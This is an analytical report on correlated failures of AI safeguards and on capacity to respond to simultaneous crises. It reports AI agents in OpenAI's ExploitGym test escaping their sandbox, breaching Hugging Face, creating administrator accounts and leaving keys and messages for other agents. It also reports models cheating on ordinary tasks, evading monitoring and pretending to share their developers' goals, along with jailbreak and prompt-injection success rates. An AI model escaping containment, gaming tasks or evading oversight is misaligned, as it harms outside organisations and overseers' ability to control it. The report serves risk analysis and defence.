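Developers add other safeguards on top of a model's own refusals. Before GPT-6.2 Astra was released, SecureBio tested several versions that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards switched on. One version lacked the biological classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers, so any refusal had to come from the model itself. On a test that asked for help evading DNA-order checks, this version refused 2.1% of requests. Comparable versions of earlier models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them.

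In some cases the model replaced the dangerous material with something harmless and kept helping. SecureBio considers this partial protection, because the same help might work on dangerous material.

SecureBio got access on 26 October 2026 and reported the problem four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request on the test even without the classifiers. In all the versions with the full set of safeguards meant for the public, the classifiers had blocked every request. The public release followed on 17 November.

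The classifiers had hidden the model's failure to refuse, so anyone who tested only the complete product would have seen perfect results and might have concluded that both layers were working. For example, if the classifiers missed 1% of requests and the model independently failed to refuse 1%, a request would get past both 0.01% of the time. With a model that refused only 2.1% of requests, the figure would be 0.98%, nearly a hundred times higher. SecureBio wants the model itself to refuse as well because a jailbreak might get past the classifiers, or a developer might switch them off for trusted users.

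This episode was a hidden fault in one layer rather than a common-cause failure, because the classifiers still worked. Engineers deal with hidden faults by testing frequently. In Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for equipment inspected at fixed intervals, halving the interval halves the chance that a shared fault has disabled both copies when someone needs them. SecureBio's test came between training and release, the last point when a repair could protect every user.

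Measuring the overlap between layers is harder than testing each layer. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that two-thirds of the refusals it recorded came from a filter that blocked the request before the model could decide, and the rest from the model. These results don't show whether the model would also have refused the requests that the filter blocked. LatchBio warns that the filter leaves only a small sample of the model's own decisions. To estimate a beta factor, testers would have to run each layer alone on the same requests and count how often both let the same request through.

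### Weaknesses across domains

Outside testers have better evidence on whether a model that is weak in one domain is weak in others. Gray Swan tests models for several hazards, and the table below shows its results for three of the newest models. The misuse rates are the chance that a single attempt gets past the model's safeguards, and the cheating rate is the share of ordinary tasks in which the model cheated.

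| Gray Swan's results | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol | Gemini 4 Neon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | 1.4% | 2.3% | 5.7% |
| Biological weapons | 2.9% | 3.3% | 6.2% |
| Cheating on tasks | 0.8% | 1.1% | 8.0% |

The three models rank in the same order on all three tests. If the tests were unrelated, this would happen by chance one time in 36. But three models is a small sample, and two of them come from the same company.

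One company's models can be strong in one respect and weak in another. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the best at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Attackers succeeded against them only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks. But Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8% of ordinary tasks, although this comparison involves different models.

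Failures match more closely among the weakest models. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download, gave in to hidden instructions 94.3% of the time and was also the easiest model to break in Gray Swan's public competition in November 2026. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones. When people run such a model on their own computers, its developer cannot put a filter around it, so the model's own refusals may be the only safeguard.

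These figures compare models with one another, so they do not show whether the same attack defeats one model in two domains, which the beta factor would describe. Given GPT-6.2 Astra's rates of 1.4% and 2.9%, the probability that an attempt works for both chemical and biological weapons could be anywhere from 0% to 1.4%. It would be 0.04% if the two successes were independent. Gray Swan presumably has the data to narrow that range, since it runs both tests. The tracker's four areas of catastrophic risk do not include cybersecurity, so it cannot show whether weak biological safeguards go together with weak cyber ones.

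A persistent attacker could succeed more often than these per-attempt rates suggest, since iAfrica reports that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure. But one dangerous answer is far from enough to make a weapon.

### Shared failures of alignment methods

Autonomy hazards can arise without an attacker, so protection against them depends more on how developers train a model to follow human intentions. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai compare seven methods for doing this with seven conditions that might make them fail. They find that the three cheapest methods share nearly all their failure conditions. The first trains a model on human ratings of its answers, the second uses ratings from an AI system, and the third uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model.

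Five conditions threaten all three methods:

- Abilities become extreme, or jump suddenly from one model to the next.
- A model learns early in training to pretend that it shares its developers' goals.
- Narrow training in one subject produces bad behaviour in many others.
- Checking a piece of work turns out to be almost as hard as doing it.
- A model draws the wrong general lesson from its training.

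The condition about narrow training matters most for links between hazard domains. Dung and Mai cite experiments in which models trained to write insecure code also behaved badly on unrelated subjects. A change in the cyber domain could similarly damage protections in biology or autonomy.

Two of the other methods, debate and representation engineering, complement each other much better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, which might expose a model that is pretending. Representation engineering detects and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. It should still work despite extreme abilities and sudden jumps, but a model that had learned to deceive early might make its results misleading. If both methods were used, only one of the seven conditions, that a model draws the wrong lesson from training, would clearly threaten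 the combination. That condition threatens six of the seven methods, so it works like the shared part of the beta-factor formula, which extra protections cannot reduce.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on argument rather than tests of the methods. Their table and text are inconsistent in places, for example on whether deception threatens a method that breaks tasks into smaller parts for weaker AI systems. A shared failure condition makes it possible for each method to fail, but how often the methods would fail together is still unknown.

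OpenAI describes four layers of protection that are meant to reduce dependence on any single safeguard. This approach depends on the layers failing in different ways. During training, when OpenAI trusts the model least, it relies more on monitoring and on sandboxes, which are closed computer environments. After release, the model's own alignment and the controls around it matter more.

One improvement in the model could weaken several of these safeguards. Monitoring works best when a model writes down its intentions, and thezvi noted that GPT-6.2 Astra is better at evading monitoring in some tests. The general skill that helps a model finish a long task might also help it escape a sandbox. OpenAI tries to check for this by having teams of its strongest models attempt to escape.

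If failures overlap this much, the most reliable new method is not always the best one to add. Suppose a developer's existing method fails 1% of the time. Adding another that also fails 1% of the time, with a beta factor of 10%, leaves a 0.11% chance that both fail. Adding a cruder method that fails 5% of the time but shares no causes of failure with the existing one leaves a 0.05% chance. Dung and Mai argue for this reason that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method whose failures are different.

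## Incidents and the capacity to respond to several crises

When safeguards fail, the harm depends partly on how well people respond. Response capacity is the number and size of crises that the available people, tools and institutions can handle at once. When two crises compete for the same staff, they do more harm than they would if they happened at separate times, so dependence between hazards raises the expected loss.

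### The cost of a second crisis

Suppose the first crisis in a decade causes a loss of 1 unit and each further one causes a loss of 5, because the responders are already busy. Two crises then cause a loss of 6 units and three cause a loss of 11. In the common-driver example, exactly one crisis happens in 13.1% of decades, exactly two in 6.2% and all three in 1.5%, so the expected loss is 0.67 units. If the hazards are independent, the percentages are 24.3%, 2.7% and 0.1%, and the expected loss is 0.42 units. The expected number of crises is 0.3 in both cases.

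| Illustration: expected loss per decade | Independent hazards | Common driver |
|---|---|---|
| Every crisis costs 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Each crisis after the first costs 5 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| The same, with a perfect biology safeguard | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| The same, with enough responders to handle two crises at a cost of 1 each | 0.30 | 0.36 |

Enough capacity to respond to a second crisis at the same time would save 0.31 units if the hazards share a driver, but only 0.11 if they are independent. If they share a driver, this capacity is worth almost as much as a safeguard that prevents every biological catastrophe. A government could build this capacity without knowing which two crises would coincide.

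The calculation treats any two crises in the same decade as simultaneous, which exaggerates the effect. If each response takes a year and two crises begin at random times in the decade, the responses overlap only 19% of the time. A shared driver would probably bring the crises closer together. If both began at random times within two years of the driver's arrival, the responses would overlap 75% of the time. If we count the extra loss only when responses overlap, the expected loss in the common-driver example is roughly 0.37 with 19% overlap and 0.58 with 75%, compared with about 0.32 for independent hazards.

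The figure of 5 units is invented, because there has been no AI catastrophe from which to estimate a real one. The incidents of 2026 were far smaller, but they give some idea of how long a response takes and who has to work on it.

### The Hugging Face breach and the disclosures that followed

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses, with the models' usual safeguards switched off. The agents escaped from their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, because they expected to find material there that would help them with the test. The dates up to OpenAI's disclosure come mostly from its August technical report.

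| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a server breaks down, staff discover that the agents had taken control of it. OpenAI rebuilds the server. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
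| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is responsible. |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to connect its agents with the attack. |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role. |
| 31 July | Anthropic discloses that Claude models compromised three organisations. |
| Early August | Meta discloses that one of its models compromised an outside organisation. |

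OpenAI connected the breach with its own test nine days after the breach began and 23 days after the first alert. Meanwhile, people were dealing with the same event without knowing it. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

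Hugging Face responded faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, with help from a Chinese open-weight model. But it could not have shut down the agents themselves, because they were running on OpenAI's computers.

OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. The leaders responsible for incidents did not know that agents were leaving messages for one another on the server, or why that mattered. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with keys that the earlier agents had left behind. The first failure contributed to the second, which is propagation, but the two also had a common cause because both models were in the same badly isolated environment.

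Every incident in the table was both a cyber event and an autonomy event, because a model broke into the systems of an organisation outside the test and no person had chosen that target. Adding a list of cyber incidents to a list of autonomy incidents would therefore count each one twice. The failures of control differed. OpenAI's agents got around the barriers between them and the internet, whereas Nairametrics reports that Anthropic and Meta had each given their models internet access by mistake.

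None of the incidents was biological, and none was close to a mass catastrophe. At Hugging Face, the agents obtained passwords, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Three companies disclosed incidents within about three weeks, which suggests a shared driver. All three had tested their models' hacking skills behind barriers that failed. But the disclosures were closer together than the incidents. Anthropic's faulty tests went back to April, according to *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026). The attention after OpenAI's announcement probably gave other companies a reason to search their records and publish what they found.

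### What the response used up

OpenAI says the response involved the whole company, with regular reports to its executives. It also brought in outside lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, and researchers from METR and from Redwood Research, which studies risks from AI systems. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. OpenAI then began rebuilding the compromised systems and shut down every task that used the model family involved. It found one more copy still in use on 29 July.

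Work on new models was also disrupted. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training of the model mainly responsible, and it later paused other training as well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cyber evaluations, paused some riskier training for several weeks, and reassigned about 150 engineers.

Halting evaluations makes it harder for developers to find out whether their next model has become dangerous. OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might be at the Critical threshold, less than three weeks after linking its agents to the Hugging Face breach. It then had to tighten security around Astra while still investigating the breach.

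The supply of independent investigators was even smaller. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, as they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt estimates that about 1,200 agents were involved. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. A few people with the right skills could hardly do that for three companies at once.

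Under rules OpenAI has since adopted, a team that is busy with one incident does not have to understand a second one before stopping it. OpenAI's monitors are meant to notify staff within about 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and the most severe alerts reach someone at any hour. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building tools that would end a test automatically if nobody answered. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This monitoring would not help with a model that other people run on their own computers.

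### An attack on the British benefits system

Four months later, a cyberattack disrupted public services on a much larger scale. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits and pensions, took down its online services on 26 November 2026. Four days later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told members of Parliament that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

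ThreatRoundup's *UK Prime Minister Says the DWP Hack Was AI-Enabled* (2026) points out that the government has not explained how the attackers got in, or whether AI helped human attackers or ran the operation itself. If AI ran the operation, the attack might also have been an autonomy event, depending on whether a person had directed it. Officials had to start restoring services without answers to these questions.

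The department continued to make regular payments throughout. AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that universal credit, which millions of people receive, was back online after six days, but pensions and disability payments were not. Staff had to do much of the work that computers had done. Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services* reports that 600 civil servants were moved to the phone lines, while Head Topics' *DWP urges public to hold off calls after AI-enabled cyber attack* reports more than 1,000 extra staff. Even so, a minister asked the public not to call except in an emergency.

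An epidemic at the same time would have made this much worse. In the second half of March 2020, when COVID-19 closed much of the British economy, about 950,000 people applied for universal credit, roughly ten times the usual number. If the online system had been down then, people who had lost their income would have had to queue for the same phone lines as everyone else, and some of the staff answering the phones would have been ill. The DWP doesn't treat disease, but a government that wants people to stay at home has to make sure they have money to live on.

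Britain's cyber specialists had other demands on them besides the DWP. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was helping the department while seeing a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on other organisations. On 1 December, it had to advise the whole country on what AISI's Zero Energy test meant for people's networks. Burnham had also ordered a rapid review of cyber defences in every government department.

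The United States also had several failures close together that month. *Inside the U.S. Plan for a 'Black' Level Cyberattack* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) lists an intrusion at a Treasury agency that tracks financial crime and a suspected breach of an FBI database. It also lists a nationwide halt to flights, a Microsoft outage and delays at a large bank, all of which had ordinary causes such as software defects and old equipment. Investigators first had to rule out an attack in those cases, so accidents use response capacity too.

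The United States faced a similar problem in 2001, when letters containing anthrax killed five people weeks after the attacks of 11 September. The FBI had to investigate both crimes, and public health laboratories tested more than 120,000 samples, most of which contained no anthrax. The two crimes had different perpetrators, which shows that crises can compete for the same investigators even without a shared cause.

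### Several reactors and several hurricanes

Nuclear accidents and natural disasters provide better evidence of what happens when emergencies coincide. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake caused a tsunami that flooded Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant with six reactors on Japan's east coast. Five of the reactors lost all alternating-current power, including from backup generators. The cores of the three reactors that had been running when the earthquake struck melted over the following days.

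The staff had to handle the three emergencies at the same time, and each one made the others harder to control. On 12 March, an explosion at reactor 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to supply the other reactors. On 14 March, an explosion at reactor 3 disrupted preparations for pumping seawater into reactor 2. Hydrogen from reactor 3 also leaked through shared pipes into the reactor 4 building, which exploded the next day even though reactor 4 contained no fuel. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

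The International Atomic Energy Agency concluded in *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015) that the plant's operators were not fully prepared for several reactors to lose power and cooling together. Their guidelines for severe accidents did not cover that combination. However, the staff brought reactors 5 and 6 safely under control by sharing the one generator that survived at reactor 6.

Regulators had mostly assessed the risk of one reactor at a time. Such an assessment can be accurate for every reactor on a site and still leave out the case where two of them need the same fire engine. Analysts knew about this gap by 1983, when they estimated the combined risk of a planned two-reactor plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire. Interest in the method grew after Fukushima, and in 2019 the International Atomic Energy Agency published technical guidance on assessing sites with several reactors.

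In the United States, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force recommended in 2011 that plants add emergency equipment for accidents at several reactors at once. The Commission's order in March 2012 required enough capacity for all the reactors on a site at the same time. Industry guidance then called for one set of portable equipment for each reactor, plus a spare.

In 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had to respond to three major hurricanes in less than four weeks. Harvey reached Texas on 25 August, Irma struck the US Virgin Islands on 6 September and Florida four days later, and Maria hit Puerto Rico on 20 September. By the time Maria arrived, FEMA had already sent most of the stock in its Puerto Rico warehouse to people affected by Irma. FEMA acknowledged in its 2018 after-action report that the warehouse had no cots or tarpaulins left.

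FEMA was also short of staff. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, examined the response in *2017 Hurricanes and Wildfires* (2018). At the peak in October 2017, 54% of deployed FEMA staff were in jobs for which they did not hold the agency's "Qualified" title. FEMA still sent thousands of people, but more of them were doing unfamiliar work.

It is hard to say how much of the suffering in Puerto Rico came from the earlier storms. The island is far from the mainland, its electricity grid was already weak, and the hurricane had also hit the local officials who would normally have led the response. A single storm of that strength would have been a disaster. The empty warehouse is the clearest sign of harm that came from the storms arriving in sequence.

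Both cases support the assumption that a second crisis can do more harm than the first, but neither shows that it does five times as much. They also support the assumption more strongly than many combinations of AI hazards would, because the reactors needed the same engineers and the hurricane victims needed the same cots, while responding to a cyberattack and an epidemic takes mostly different resources.

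### Which responders the hazards share

| Responder | Cyber | Biological | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's security and safety staff | Yes | Yes, to check accounts and withdraw a model | Yes |
| Cyber agencies and security firms | Yes | Only if attackers also hit computers | Yes |
| Public health agencies and laboratories | Rarely | Yes | Rarely |
| Hospitals | If the attack disrupts them | Yes | If systems fail |
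| Police and intelligence agencies | Yes | Yes | Until they know that no person was responsible |
| Ministers and central crisis staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cyber and autonomy crises share almost all their responders. Containing a rogue system requires cyber specialists to find and close its routes through computer networks. Responding to OpenAI's incident also required people who understand why models behave as they do. OpenAI found that such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so it is centralising its response procedures and deciding in advance who may stop a test.

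A biological crisis would need the same responders as the other two mainly at the developer and at the top of government. If someone had used a model to help make a pathogen, the developer's staff would have to search its records for the person, work out what the model had revealed and decide whether to withdraw the model. Only they could do this quickly. A cyber disaster caused by the same model would occupy the same people, and withdrawing the model would be part of the response to both.

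Responders to different crises also depend on the same infrastructure. Matthews, in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, cites a 2018 report in which American infrastructure advisers warned that a major electricity grid failure could disrupt water, communications, transport, banking, fuel and healthcare. An epidemic response needs nearly all of these. Responders to a cyberattack also need electricity and communications, so the cause of a power cut can be hard to repair while the power is out.

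### Plans and exercises

Governments have plans for each kind of crisis. The American plan for cyber emergencies dates from 2016, and the government published a draft update in December 2024. According to Matthews, the draft uses a six-level scale to grade incidents, from white (insignificant) to black (an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives).

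The American definition of a significant cyber incident includes a group of related incidents that are serious when taken together, so the cyber response plan would suit ten simultaneous attacks that all used the same AI model. An epidemic would fall to different agencies under a separate plan. The country's general framework for all emergencies could in principle connect the two plans, but a framework doesn't determine which agency gets the last team of specialists when both ask for it.

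In 2017, the WannaCry malware disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England. The National Audit Office (2017) found in *Investigation: WannaCry cyber attack and the NHS* that the health department had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally, so it was not immediately clear who should lead the response.

Preparing for one emergency can also displace preparations for another. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found in its first report (2024) that planning for a no-deal exit from the EU took staff away from pandemic planning in the years before COVID-19.

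The NCSC's advice after Zero Energy comes closest to preparing organisations for several problems at once. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the agency advised organisations to make sure they could isolate and recover damaged systems while keeping critical services running, to test their backups, and to practise their response. Engadget adds that the agency now considers analyses of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier outdated.

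A hospital that can work without its computers for a week is better prepared for a cyberattack during an epidemic, whatever caused either of them. Governments can therefore usefully advise hospitals to practise this even without knowing how likely the combination is. But practice prepares each organisation separately, and it would not provide more outside specialists if hundreds of organisations needed them in the same week. In an open letter to business leaders, the UK government acknowledged that its own action would not be enough and promised a national plan for cyber threats.

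Executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies are also planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026). They think the most likely catastrophe is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. OpenAI confirmed that its teams work through a range of scenarios. But the planning Curi describes focuses on educating members of Congress, in the hope of influencing the laws that would follow. That may be politically sensible, but it doesn't add people who could contain an attack.

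A pre-mortem assumes that a failure has already happened and works backwards to its causes. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, does this for a cyber, biological or chemical attack and looks for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could contribute to it. It offers nine falsifiable predictions and two hypothetical scenarios.

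The method works well for causes that several hazards share, since a single mistake, such as releasing a model with weak safeguards, could contribute to any of the three kinds of attack. But the paper is about the first major event. A government could extend the exercise by supposing that a second attack, in another domain, began while responders were still dealing with the first. It would then have to name the people both responses would need.

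None of these plans was written for AI-related crises in several domains at once. Governments may have secret plans or exercises that cover this, and an all-purpose crisis team might improvise well. Improvising would be easier if officials had already agreed on who can order a developer to withdraw a model. According to Nairametrics, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026, which would let American authorities order the shutdown of dangerous AI systems. According to Curi, experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

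### Whether the responders are separate enough

A critic could accept all this and still think the danger is small, because cyber and biological responders are mostly different people who use different skills and supplies. On this view, a crisis in one domain would do little to weaken the response to a crisis in the other.

If each further crisis added 2 units of loss instead of 5, the expected loss would be 0.39 in the common-driver example and 0.33 for independent hazards, so the gap would shrink from 0.25 to 0.06. If a second crisis added less loss than the first, perhaps because an emergency team was already at work, dependence would lower the expected loss.

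In May 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's national health service, which responded by shutting down all its IT systems. Hospitals went back to paper and cancelled many appointments, and it took about four months to restore nearly all the systems. Vaccinations continued, and the country's pandemic response did not collapse. But the pandemic was more than a year old by then, and procedures for handling it were well established. An attack in the first weeks might have done much more harm.

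The critic's argument is therefore fairly strong when a cyberattack and an epidemic of moderate size coincide, and weak when a cyber crisis and an autonomy crisis do. It also fails in the worst cases, when one crisis disables what the response to the other needs. The extra loss probably differs for each pair of hazards, and a single figure for every pair, such as the 5 units in the example, is too crude for planning.

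### Whether first incidents improve readiness

Another reply is that a first incident makes people better prepared for the next. Rai reports in *Dario Amodei to Sam Altman* that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described the recent incidents as early warning shots. As in the earlier example, a small incident can lead people to remove a shared driver before any catastrophe.

There is some evidence that lessons from one domain carry over to others. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the AI industry had benefited from seeing cyber skills develop first, and that it would need to restrict access to advanced scientific abilities in a similar way (The Irish Times' *One screw-up ... and we will destroy any remaining trust*). Anthropic already sends most biology and chemistry requests to an older model that it considers safer in those subjects.

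Preparation for biological risks is less advanced, however. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, told the same newspaper that scientists and policymakers were "unprepared", though he added that they had not reached a consensus on the size of the risk. A researcher at SecureBio said that a jump in cyber skill is easy to detect, whereas detecting one in biology usually takes slow and expensive laboratory experiments. Nobody can safely test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon from start to finish. There may therefore be less warning of biological risks than of cyber risks.

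The Hugging Face breach is a mixed example. OpenAI had two warnings, on 27 June and 5 July, and fixed the weaknesses it had noticed. It then resumed its tests, and a day later agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server. The repairs had addressed the particular routes the agents had used but not the underlying cause, which was a persistent and skilled model in a poorly isolated environment. The company did much more after the breach.

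Learning also takes time. OpenAI published its lessons about six weeks after the breach, and American nuclear plants had until the end of 2016 to meet the order that followed Fukushima. But the three explosions at Fukushima came within three days of each other. If a shared driver brings crises close together, the second may begin before anyone has learned from the first, while the people who would make the improvements are still dealing with the damage.

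So first incidents help most when they are small and the next crisis is years away. A developer can lengthen that interval somewhat by withdrawing a model after an incident and keeping it offline until it is repaired. Rai reports that Altman has called for faster reporting of incidents and for secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts. Either measure might have spared Hugging Face and OpenAI several days of investigating the same attack separately.
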